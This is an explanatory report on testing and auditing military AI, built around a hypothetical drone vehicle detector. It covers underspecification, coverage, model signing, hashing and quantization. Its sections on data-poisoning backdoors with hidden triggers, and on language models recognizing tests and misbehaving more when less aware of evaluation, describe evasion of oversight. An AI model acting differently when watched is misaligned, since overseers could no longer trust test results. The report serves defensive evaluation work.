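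Some checks need no statistics. The drone measures its height and camera angle, so it can warn the operator whenever either leaves the range in the requirement. For radar, Shaya similarly recommends sending a picture to an analyst if its viewing angle is far from every angle in the reference library.

### Equal scores, different detectors

Two detectors with the same test score can respond differently to the same new conditions, because many different rules can produce that score, and the test doesn't show which one each detector learned. Researchers call this *underspecification*.

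The best-known demonstration is by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 image classifiers on the same pictures with the same program, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The classifiers scored almost the same on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9 percent and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then tested them on altered copies of the test pictures.

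| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Lower quality: pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 |

Much of the drop in scores is due to ordinary distribution shift, which affected all 50 classifiers. Underspecification explains why their scores spread more widely on altered pictures. Scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on standard ones, and a classifier's score on standard pictures did not predict its score on the altered ones. The classifiers also disagreed about individual pictures. Two of them gave different answers about half the time on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, compared with a quarter of the time on standard pictures of the same kinds of object.

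Novak told defense officials that the 50 versions of the classifier showed "wildly different performance", which overstates the differences on most of these tests. If the scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the versions scored between 17 and 22 percent. That spread matters less than the drop from 76 percent.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found a much larger effect on a different measure. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, and all reached about 99.4 percent accuracy. They then used a verification tool to try to prove, for each of 100 pictures, that no tiny change in brightness could alter the answer. The tool succeeded for 54 percent of the pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points between networks. Part of that spread may come from the tool, which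 had five minutes per picture, and a missing proof doesn't mean that a network is fragile. Even so, an army that relied on such proofs could not carry them over from one training run to the next.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) draws a related conclusion for medical imaging, that researchers need stronger evidence to call one model better than another once they allow for differences between random seeds.

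The drone program could respond by training several versions and fielding the one that does best in difficult conditions, an approach Novak calls expensive. That version may also have done best by chance. Le and Cao split their 100 pictures in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for pictures of frost on Mars. A program that chooses a version this way needs fresh pictures to confirm the choice. It should also run the stress tests on the version it intends to field, because results from another version may not apply.

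### Between the test points

Engineers routinely test a product at a few points and assume that it behaves similarly in between. If a drone's wing holds at 50 and 70 knots, the physics of wings justifies expecting it to hold at 60, but engineers have no such theory for how a trained model behaves between tested conditions.

A model is *brittle* if it fails when conditions change slightly. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted by Defense One, uses the word for an algorithm that cannot adapt "to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Sudden failures can also occur inside the tested range. The Department of Defense lists sensitivity to small changes in input as one reason testers cannot easily generalize from particular results.

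A much simplified detector shows where this sensitivity can come from. It multiplies each of a million brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If every brightness value moves by 1/256 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.004. If every value moves in the direction that raises the score, the score changes by 3.9, about a thousand times as much. A person would not see the change to the picture in either case. Testers who add random noise to their pictures will almost never produce the harmful combination, so good results in their tests are little evidence of how the detector would respond to it.

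Accuracy can also drop across larger gaps between test points. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at certain downward angles and tested them at others. A network trained at 15 and 60 degrees was right 72.6 percent of the time on new images at those two angles. It scored 57.9 percent at 30 degrees and 56.9 percent at 45, so a tester who checked only 15 and 60 degrees might overestimate its accuracy in between.

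Training at angles on both sides of the test angle did not help much either. Networks trained at 30 degrees alone scored 71.0 percent at 45 degrees, and those trained at both 30 and 60 scored 71.3. Accuracy depended instead on the distance to the nearest training angle, averaging 57 percent at a distance of 15 degrees, 39 percent at 30 and 26 percent at 45. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and small, so a network with plenty of data at every angle might do better. This is a reason to test the drone's detector at heights and angles with few training pictures, since tests at the best-covered heights will overstate its accuracy.

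### How much can a test set cover?

Coverage measures are meant to reveal such gaps. The Department of Defense suggests one kind that measures how much the test data differ from the training data, and another that checks whether the dataset contains the combinations of features that occur in operations.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Five height bands, four kinds of terrain, five levels of light, and netting or none make 5 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 200 combinations. If the army spreads 4,000 test vehicles evenly, each combination gets 20, which is too few for even the shortest plan for demonstrating 90 percent. If the army also tests eight directions a vehicle can face, there are 1,600 combinations with two or three vehicles each.

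Testers can reduce the number of combinations they test with combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between a few factors at a time. A well-chosen set of 40 of the 1,600 combinations includes every *pair* of values, such as woods with dusk, or dusk with netting. These tests would catch a detector that always fails on netted vehicles at dusk, but could miss one that fails only on netted vehicles in woods at dusk. Most sets of three values never appear in the 40 combinations. Coverage measures of this sort also leave out any condition that testers didn't think to list.

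Coverage is still worth reporting, because an empty cell is a definite warning that the detector was not tested in those conditions. A full cell is weaker evidence, because the detector may have been tested on only two vehicles that were easy to see.

### Behavior that waits for a trigger

A model can also work properly on every ordinary input but misbehave on special ones. One cause is *data poisoning*, in which an attacker manipulates the data developers use to build or check a model. The backdoored models in IARPA's TrojAI program were of this general type.

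Ordinary tests are almost useless against this threat. If the trigger occurs by chance in one picture in a million, 4,000 test pictures have about a 0.4 percent chance of containing it, so the detector's score will almost certainly be the same with or without the hidden behavior. Choosing the sample more carefully doesn't help, because the sample represents normal operations and the attacker relies on an abnormal input. The statistical guarantee still holds on average, but it doesn't protect a crew that encounters the trigger.

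The Department of Defense requires live-fire testing, which assesses how well systems survive attacks and destroy targets, to include data poisoning and attempts to evade a model or extract information from it. The department's manual lists these threats but does not explain how testers should look for a trigger they don't know. Searching a model's weights finds some backdoors, as the TrojAI results showed. Controlling the training data makes poisoning harder. Independent test data help if the attacker could not reach their source, since poisoned test data could hide the fault, but they are no more likely to contain an unknown trigger.

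### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a vehicle detector, a language model can reason about whether it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413 records) or real use (333 records). The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

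Part of this ability may be sensitivity to style. All the models tended to judge that text written by Claude came from real use, and which model had written a record accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues corrected for some of this. They also asked the models outright whether records came from real use, so their results show what the models can recognize when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

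The evidence on whether models' awareness of being tested changes their behavior is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to say that it was in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they seemed to be under observation. It also cites a 2026 finding that the awareness models express has limited effect on their behavior.

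An army can't conclude that the model it fields behaves consistently just because most models do. A model's awareness of being tested can also make the results hard to interpret, even when the model does nothing wrong. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated. The evaluator could no longer tell whether good behavior in the test meant good behavior elsewhere. A model that never mentions the test may still be aware of it.

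Testers can make their scenarios more like real use, and use a benchmark such as EvalDetectBench to find out which scenarios a model can recognize as tests. They can also compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its behavior in the field. That comparison is the more direct check, but it comes after the military has started to rely on the model.

### What the manual leaves out

*DoD Manual 5000.101* does not cover language models. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as the drone's detector does. It excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning and "other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense promised to update the manual when test procedures for these types of AI mature. The Department of War's list of current rules, *DoW Issuances*, includes a testing manual from February 2026 but still lists 5000.101 with its original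 date of December 9, 2024, and no change number. The department's 2025 test guidebook also leaves generative AI to future releases.

The military has not waited for those procedures. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, which would include those in a revised manual.

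## What does a physical audit of a trained model check?

A test result applies only to the version that the testers ran. If detector 3.2 finds 93 percent of armored vehicles and the contractor then ships a version trained a week later, the army has test results for a version it didn't receive. In the physical audit, auditors compare the delivered item with its approved documents to catch such a mix-up. According to the Department of Defense, they also verify that anything the contractor redesigned after the functional audit still meets the specification.

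### What the contractor delivers

For software, the key document is the version description, and NASA expects a physical audit to confirm that the delivered software matches it. The Department of Defense's instructions for writing one, *Software Version Description (SVD)* (2000), require a list of every computer file in the release. The contractor must also list the changes since the previous version, the known errors and any data specific to one site, and explain how to check that the software is installed properly. (The department revised *Software Version Description (SVD)* in 2013 and 2021.)

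For detector 3.2, the list might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Files | Contents | Effect of a wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in four files | Millions of numbers from the training run | Unknown until somebody tests it |
| Network layout | The order of the multiplications and additions | The program fails to start or returns meaningless scores |
| Preprocessing settings | Picture size, brightness scale, color order | The network receives pictures unlike its training pictures |
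| Class list | 1 = armored vehicle, 2 = truck | With two lines swapped, the drone reports every tank as a truck |
| Decision threshold | Report boxes that score at least 0.60 | More missed vehicles or more false alarms |
| Runtime | The program that does the arithmetic on the drone's processor | Scores change, usually slightly |

A contractor who lists only the weights, which are by far the largest files, leaves out other settings that affect what the operator sees, such as the detection threshold. Suppose the network gives five boxes in a picture scores of 0.92, 0.74, 0.66, 0.55 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.60, the drone reports three vehicles. With a threshold of 0.80, it reports one. Changing the threshold therefore changes the detection rate even when the weights stay the same.

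Preprocessing matters just as much. If the camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and the software shrinks them to 640, a tank 30 pixels long becomes 10 pixels long. If someone changes the setting to 960, the tank becomes 15 pixels long. Developers often train networks on brightness values between 0 and 1, so a drone that supplies values between 0 and 255 gives the network inputs up to 255 times too large.

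Auditors can easily overlook such settings, because they may be in a small text file that technicians are free to edit. The version description's heading for site-specific data, "adaptation data", is a natural place to record a threshold that differs between brigades. For a language model, the list would also include the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces, and any standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

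### How a hash identifies a file

Auditors compare hashes, which are short values computed from a file's contents. They do this because they can't compare millions of weights by eye and can't rely on a file's name or date, which are easy to change.

A toy hash function starts with a total of 7. For each number in the file, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the number and keeps the last three digits. For a file that contains 4, 6 and 9, the totals are 221, 857 and 576, so the hash is 576. If the 4 becomes a 5, the totals are 222, 888 and 537, so the hash changes to 537. This function would detect an accidental change, but a forger could quickly find another file that gives 576 because there are only 1,000 possible results.

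A real hash function such as SHA-384 works through the file in blocks of 1,024 bits and mixes each block into a running state in 80 rounds. The resulting hash is 384 bits long, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits. A forger who wanted a different file with the same hash would need about 2^384 attempts by trial and error, and nobody knows a practical shortcut. A dishonest contractor might instead prepare two detectors with the same hash, one to test and one to ship. This is easier because any matching pair will do, but it would still take about 2^192 attempts.

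### One signature for many files

A large model may come in dozens of files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing them all at once, developed by an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signer makes a manifest, which lists every file with its hash, and then signs the manifest. If someone alters one of the detector's four weights files, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If they also edit the manifest to fit, the signature check fails.

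A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one for everybody else. Small numbers are enough to illustrate RSA, an older method. Suppose the public key is 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the manifest's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. An auditor raises 16 to the third power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone changes the manifest so that its hash becomes 5, the check fails. With real keys, which are hundreds of digits long, only the holder of the private key can compute a signature that passes.

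The public key doesn't reveal who holds the private one, so the auditor also needs a certificate, in which a trusted organization links the key to a name. With Sigstore, an open-source project, signers don't have to manage long-lived keys. The project's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a user checking a model against a signature, the signer's claimed identity and the service that confirms that identity. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* adds that Sigstore can record each signing in a log, which anyone can use to verify a signature.

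A military program that does not want a public record of every release can use a private Sigstore installation or its own certificates, both of which Maruseac and colleagues' format accepts. The *Model Signing* software can also use keys held in hardware devices.

Model-signing tools are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of the software that April. The specification followed in June. It reserved space for extra facts, such as the sources of the training data, but left support for them until later. *Signing ML Artifacts* (CoSAI, 2025), which the industry's Coalition for Secure AI approved that September, also aims to provide tamper-proof records of such facts.

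### Auditing detector 3.2

The auditors begin by listing every file the contractor delivered and comparing the list with the version description. They should look for extra files as well as missing ones. A leftover settings file could override the approved threshold when the software starts, and auditors who check only the files in the version description would miss it.

Next they compute the hashes on their own computer and compare them with the manifest. They verify the signature with a public key obtained separately, because anyone who could replace the delivered files could also replace a key that came with them.

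The same hashes should appear in the functional audit's test report. If the report identifies the model only as "detector 3.2", the auditors can show that they have the approved files, but not that anybody tested those files. The hashes should also appear in the record of the training run, which connects the weights to dataset version 7.

Then the auditors check a drone. The version number on its screen is only a label somebody typed in, so it is better to have the drone compute the hashes of its stored files. Tampered software could return the expected values. To rule that out, the auditors can remove the storage and read it on another computer. Alternatively, a security chip in the drone can measure the software as it starts and sign the hashes together with a random number the auditors just chose, so that the drone can't replay an old answer. The auditors also have to confirm which files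 the software opens, since version 3.2 may be stored correctly while the drone still runs 3.1.

The result for one drone can soon go out of date. A mechanic who repairs it with a processor card from another drone may unknowingly install detector 3.1. Computing the hashes takes seconds, so the army could repeat this check before every flight.

### Files that run code when loaded

Auditors should finish checking hashes and signatures before anyone loads the model, because some model files can run code as soon as they are loaded. Python, the language most developers use for machine learning, has a standard format for saving data called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and these can tell Python to call a function by name. An attacker can use such an instruction to delete files or send them elsewhere.

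PyTorch, a common toolkit for training networks, has long used pickle in its model files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has refused by default to call functions outside an approved list when loading these files. That year its maintainers disclosed that a specially made file could bypass the same restriction in earlier versions.

Other formats contain no instructions. A safetensors file has a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program only has to copy them, so loading the file won't run an attacker's code, though the weights may still contain a backdoor.

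Hashing a pickle file is safe because the hashing program treats it as plain data. A signature check shows whether anyone altered the file after the contractor signed it. It won't help if the contractor built on a malicious file from the internet and signed the result, so the contract should require a format that cannot contain executable instructions. The contractor should also convert the files before the functional tests, because conversion changes their hashes.

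### Bills of materials

A manifest identifies the files but not what went into them, so software buyers increasingly ask for a bill of materials, a list of the components a product contains. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organization OWASP. CycloneDX has had entries for trained models and datasets since 2023, and SPDX since 2024.

In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats record a model's history without cryptographic verification. Both can hold file hashes, so the criticism applies mainly to the history. A supplier can list dataset version 7 with the correct hash and still have trained the detector on different data. Sharif finds a similar gap in Sigstore, which signs stored model files but doesn't cover where the training data came from.

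Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, proposes a standard bill of materials that would accompany every model passed between US services. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, lists seven parts:

- a model card
- a data card
- a record of how the developers trained the model
- a list of pretrained components
- a list of software libraries
- the results of security tests
- the government's rights to use each component

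The list of pretrained components could matter a great deal for the drone, because developers often start from weights that another organization has trained. Courtney notes that some of these weights have licenses that rule out government use, and the law may forbid others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the department may not use AI systems from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea without a waiver. An auditor can't tell from a hash that the detector started out as a banned model, but a bill of materials would show it if the supplier filled it in honestly.

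None of Courtney's seven parts is a list of hashes for the model's own files. The bill of materials would therefore need a manifest of those hashes attached, or it could describe the wrong model. Courtney also quotes Congress's statement that policies on software bills of materials "should also apply, where feasible, to AI systems". The words "where feasible" leave the department some room to decide.

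### Which algorithms the drone may use

The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which cryptographic methods US national-security systems may use. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) classes weapon systems and most other Department of Defense systems as national-security systems, so the NSA's rules would very probably apply to the drone if the US Army bought it.

NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) approves SHA-384 and SHA-512 for general hashing. For signatures, it approves ML-DSA-87 for any purpose, and LMS and XMSS for software and firmware. RSA must be replaced because a large enough quantum computer could break it. Maruseac and colleagues give SHA-256 as their example hash, but NSA doesn't approve it for general use. A contractor who copied the example could deliver a sound manifest that the army isn't allowed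 to accept, so the contract should name the algorithms.

The signature schemes LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions. Each private key contains a limited supply of one-time keys, and using one twice makes forgery easier, so the NSA recommends that signing hardware track which ones have been used. These schemes suit a detector with a few releases a year. A developer who signs the output of every training run could use up the supply, and the NSA considers ML-DSA reasonable for that kind of work.

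ML-DSA's security depends on lattice problems, and at the end of November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for some of them. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, finds that the algorithm needs vastly more computation against the current standards than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the algorithm doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. However, CIRG expects the attack to improve. It recommends systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, and encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics. In 2024 the NSA said it would not require such combinations for security because it was confident in the algorithms it had approved, and warned that the added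 complexity can sometimes weaken security.

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that on December 2 the NSA pressed owners to speed up the change and stressed that they must be able to replace their cryptography. Replacing it is especially hard on a drone that may serve for 20 years, because the code that checks signatures at startup is often fixed for the life of the hardware.

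The 2024 document requires new acquisitions to comply from January 1, 2027, but this deadline is also looser than it appears. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) said that new commercial systems must be "capable of supporting" quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, which doesn't necessarily mean using them. According to atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, the government's evaluation program for commercial security products will accept, until the end of 2027, products that meet only the previous list of algorithms.

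### What Congress requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defense act, requires the Department of Defense to adopt a cybersecurity policy for its AI by mid-June 2026. The policy must address "model tampering" and "model serialization attacks", which exploit how programs save and load models, as in the pickle example. It must also set standards for testing and auditing to protect AI systems from corruption and unauthorized manipulation.

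*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers tampering, data poisoning and other supply chain risks, and that procurement rules will impose on contractors. Congress defined the protected technology broadly, to include source code, model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a model, so the detector's preprocessing code and threshold should count too. However, the department must weigh the benefits of any security requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

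Neither section mentions hashes, signatures or configuration audits. A signed manifest would be an obvious way to detect tampering with a delivered model, but the department can choose other methods.

### What a matching hash proves

If every hash matches, the signature is valid, and the signer has kept the private key secret, the auditors can conclude that the delivered files are identical, bit for bit, to the approved ones. This conclusion is more certain than most audit findings.

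A matching hash shows that a drone carries the approved weights, but it is no evidence that the detector works. A contractor can also hash and sign a file of random weights. The hash doesn't show who trained the model or on which pictures, either. If an attacker slipped poisoned pictures into the dataset, the backdoor was already in the weights when the contractor computed the hash, so a match on every drone confirms only that they all carry the same backdoored weights.

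Maruseac and colleagues write that successful verification confirms a model as "untampered and authentic", but this holds only from the moment of signing. A signature's value also depends on what the signer checked. If a server automatically signs the output of every training run, its signature shows only that the files came from that server. If a test director signs the manifest after the functional audit, that signature can mean that these files passed. The program should use a separate key for each purpose so that nobody confuses the two signatures.

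A hash mismatch proves only that the files differ by at least one bit. The difference may be a date in the file's header, and even two files with different weights throughout can compute the same function. The auditors should still reject the file, because the hash doesn't show whether the difference is harmless.

### Easier or emptier?

A physical audit is in some ways easier for a trained model than for most military equipment. When auditors inspect a radio, they compare its parts with drawings, which can fall out of date, and they usually look at only one or a few units. With the detector, they can check every bit on every drone, and the approved weights file is itself the most exact description of the weights.

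Skeptics can object that a physical audit of the detector can find a bad copy of its weights but not a bad design. When auditors examine the autopilot, they compare its code with a separate description of its design, and a disagreement between the two may reveal a mistake. The Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate's *Physical Configuration Audit Checklist* (2018) includes "updated design descriptions or other means of design portrayal" among the items auditors need. The detector's weights have no such description, so the auditors compare a file with a copy of itself.

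The audit is also less useful for long-term support, one of its original purposes. With accurate drawings, a factory can make a spare part or an engineer can improve it. The army can make more copies of the detector from the approved weights alone, but without the dataset, the training program and the settings, it would struggle to stop the detector from marking combine harvesters as tanks.

The audit should therefore include those as well. NASA already expects a version description to cover the methods and resources needed to re-create the software. With ordinary code, an auditor can sometimes rebuild the program from its source and get the same hash. Doing that for the detector would require repeating the training, which is expensive. Even with the same random seed, the weights may differ slightly because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order. Auditors could still retrain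 the detector once and compare its test scores with those of the delivered version. Similar scores would be some evidence that the records are complete enough to use. The best time to do this is before another company takes over the retraining, much as the Department of Defense advises a new physical audit when a different contractor takes over production of a complex item.

Comparing weights files reveals nothing about the design, as the skeptics say, and this makes the comparison more important. Nobody can read a changed weight and judge whether the old test results still apply, so the army can rely on those results only if it can show that the files are identical.

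## Is the deployed model the one that was tested?

If the hash of the file on a drone matches the one in the test report, the drone carries the file that the testers ran. But contractors often convert a model after testing so it can run on a smaller processor, and the converted file has a different hash. Even an unconverted file can give different outputs on different processors. In both cases, the army needs other evidence that the 93 percent result in the test report applies to the drones it flies.

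### How conversion changes a model

Developers usually train a detector on powerful computers that store each weight as a 32-bit number. A drone has less memory and power, so engineers shrink the model. The most common method is *quantization*, which replaces these numbers with shorter ones, often whole numbers from −128 to 127. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of mismatches between training and deployment, gives the usual formulas:

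integer = round(value ÷ scale) + zero point

recovered value = scale × (integer − zero point)

With a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0, a weight of 0.463 becomes 46, which represents 0.46. A weight of 0.458 also becomes 46, so the difference between them is lost. A weight of 1.5 would become 150, which is out of range, so the software stores 127 instead, which represents 1.27.

Engineers often quantize the model's intermediate results and outputs too. To choose the scales, they run the model on a few hundred sample inputs, called calibration data, and note the range of values that occur.

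Quantizing a detector with a badly matched scale can disable it. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a detector that returned no detections after quantization because its box coordinates and scores were in one block of numbers with a single scale. If the coordinates run from 0 to 640 and 256 integers are available, each integer step represents about 2.5. Scores never exceed 1, which is less than half a step, so every score rounds to zero. The 8-bit detector in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) failed in a similar way, with nonzero coordinates and a class score of zero at all 8,400 positions, but the researchers did not find the cause.

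*Pruning* removes weights or whole units that seem to contribute little. If a unit is active in only one picture in a thousand, removing it barely affects the average score. But that unit might be the one the model needs to detect tanks under an unusual camouflage net.

*Compilation* translates the model into instructions for a particular processor. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) reports that files compiled with TensorRT, a tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA, don't work across different graphics processor (GPU) designs, so the researchers rebuilt theirs on the device they used in the field. An army whose drones carry two GPU designs would need two compiled files, each with its own hash and evidence.

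A compiler may also replace an operation with one that is not quite equivalent. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026), 8-bit conversion lowered one damage detector's score on a standard accuracy measure by only 0.31 points. A more complex model lost 3.24 points at 16 bits, a precision at which rounding normally does little harm. The researchers suspect that the compiled version used a slightly different resampling convention, which shifted the data by a fraction of a grid cell.

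### Same accuracy, different answers

Engineers commonly accept a converted model if its accuracy matches the original's. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested that practice on four image classifiers and one classifier of sentence sentiment. Rane converted them with four widely used tools and compared each version's outputs with the original's on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences.

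All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same answers as the original model every time. One image classifier lost 9 points of accuracy when one tool converted it to 8-bit arithmetic and 84 points when another tool did. Any accuracy check would catch losses that large. But four 8-bit conversions of the other image classifiers changed between 2.4 and 4.1 percent of the answers while keeping accuracy within a point of the original.

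The table breaks down the worst of those four. Rane reports the first two counts, and the others follow from the 4.07 percent of answers that changed.

| Effect of conversion | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 102 |
| Right answer became wrong | 114 |
| One wrong answer replaced another | about 104 |
| Same answer | about 7,534 |

Accuracy fell by only 12 images, or 0.15 points, although about 320 answers changed.

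Compression can also change a language model's answers with little effect on its accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compression usually moved accuracy by no more than 2 percent but often changed 5 percent or more of the answers, and in one case 13.6 percent. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization of a model that answers questions about pictures changed 265 of 9,000 answers and barely moved its accuracy.

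Such swaps can matter to the drone's contract. Suppose 800 of the 4,000 test vehicles were under nets, and detector 3.2 found 656 of those (82 percent) and 3,064 of the 3,200 in the open. After conversion, it finds 60 fewer vehicles under nets and 60 more in the open. Its overall rate is still 93 percent, but its rate under nets is now 74.5 percent, so at least one netted subgroup is now below the 80 percent the contract requires.

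That example is invented, but the pattern is plausible. When conversion preserved accuracy, Rane found that most of the changed answers were ones where the original model's top two probabilities were close. In one typical case, the original model gave a dog a 14 percent probability of being a golden retriever and 12 percent of being a cocker spaniel, and an 8-bit version reversed the order. Similarly, vehicles under nets probably score close to the drone's reporting threshold more often than vehicles in the open do.

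Rane turned this into a check that needs only 200 images, chosen before any conversion as the ones on which the original model was least decided. Each converted version was later run on them. At least one answer changed for all 40 of the image-model conversions that altered 0.5 percent or more of the answers on the full test, and none changed for the 27 that had altered nothing. A random set of 200 images missed two of the 40. For the drone, engineers could use the pictures whose scores are closest to the 0.60 threshold. The check can show that answers have changed but not whether the new ones are worse, so engineers would still need to examine them.

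In the same experiment, two 8-bit versions made by the same tool with different sets of 256 calibration images disagreed on 3.4 percent of the test images, almost as often as either disagreed with the original. The contractor should therefore record the calibration images in the version description, along with the tool's version and settings. Even "32-bit" can be ambiguous, because TensorRT may by default use faster, less precise arithmetic for 32-bit models, which changed nine answers from one classifier.

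### When one file gives different outputs

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. On an ordinary computer, which keeps about 16 digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

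A detector may add up thousands of products to compute the value of one unit. To save time, a processor splits the sum among many circuits that work in parallel and then combines their partial totals. Different processors split the sum differently. On a GPU, the order of addition can also depend on how the chip schedules the work, so the same chip may give slightly different results on two runs.

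On a shared server, a language model's answer to an officer's question can also depend on how many other people are using the system. Servers group requests into batches to save time, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPUs split their sums differently depending on the batch size. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that if two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

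A detector that handles one picture at a time is less exposed. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran a small 32-bit image classifier on one chip with two pieces of execution software. The raw outputs differed on all 1,000 test images, but the predicted labels were always the same. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs with both pieces of software and on all four small computers they tried, all with ARM processors.

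Whole numbers help because computers add them exactly, in any order. But the software must still rescale and round the totals, and routines may do this differently. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit model file on several kinds of processor. Two processors gave the same answers on all 1,000 images when they used the same integer routine, but on only 958 to 965 when their routines differed, although accuracy held steady. The 32-bit version gave the same answers everywhere Shin measured it.

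One study finds 8-bit models more repeatable than 32-bit ones, and the other finds the reverse. This is partly because Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra compared every bit of the output, while Shin compared only the top answer. The two studies also used different software. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found two different integer routines whose outputs matched exactly, so routines that round in the same way can agree. They expect the match to fail on some Intel-type processors, which can cut off large intermediate totals. An army therefore has to compare the processors and software it will actually use, because choosing a number format doesn't settle the question.

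Shin also found a much worse failure, in which one Qualcomm accelerator ignored the scales in the file and used its own. The model compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 75 percent to 0.5 percent. Auditors who compared the supplied file's hash with the approved hash would have found nothing wrong.

Auditors should also check which software runs the model. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra once requested a particular execution program, and the system accepted the request but silently used another. They discovered the substitution only because they had logged which program ran.

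### What repeatable outputs cost

Engineers can remove much of this variation by making the software add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. According to *DiFR* (2025), this gives identical results as long as the model, the software and the type of processor stay the same. A checker can then run the model again and look for an exact match. This is harder with large language models because servers often split them across several GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes that the way a server splits the model can also change its outputs.

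Software that must always add numbers in the same order will be slower than necessary at some loads, because the fastest order depends on how many requests the GPU is handling. With a single request, the GPU works fastest if it splits each sum among many circuits so that none is idle. With hundreds of requests, it can keep the circuits busy without splitting the sums.

Another option is to use more precise arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this reduces the variation between runs by making rounding errors smaller, but can't guarantee identical results. More precise arithmetic also needs more memory, which is why engineers shortened the numbers in the first place.

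Repeatability should be practical on the drone, because the army controls the processor and the software, and the detector handles one picture at a time. If the detector runs repeatably, the auditors can store a hash of its outputs on a fixed set of pictures, then check whether any given drone produces the same hash. This would detect the Qualcomm failure, which a hash of the weights would miss.

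### Can an auditor rebuild the model?

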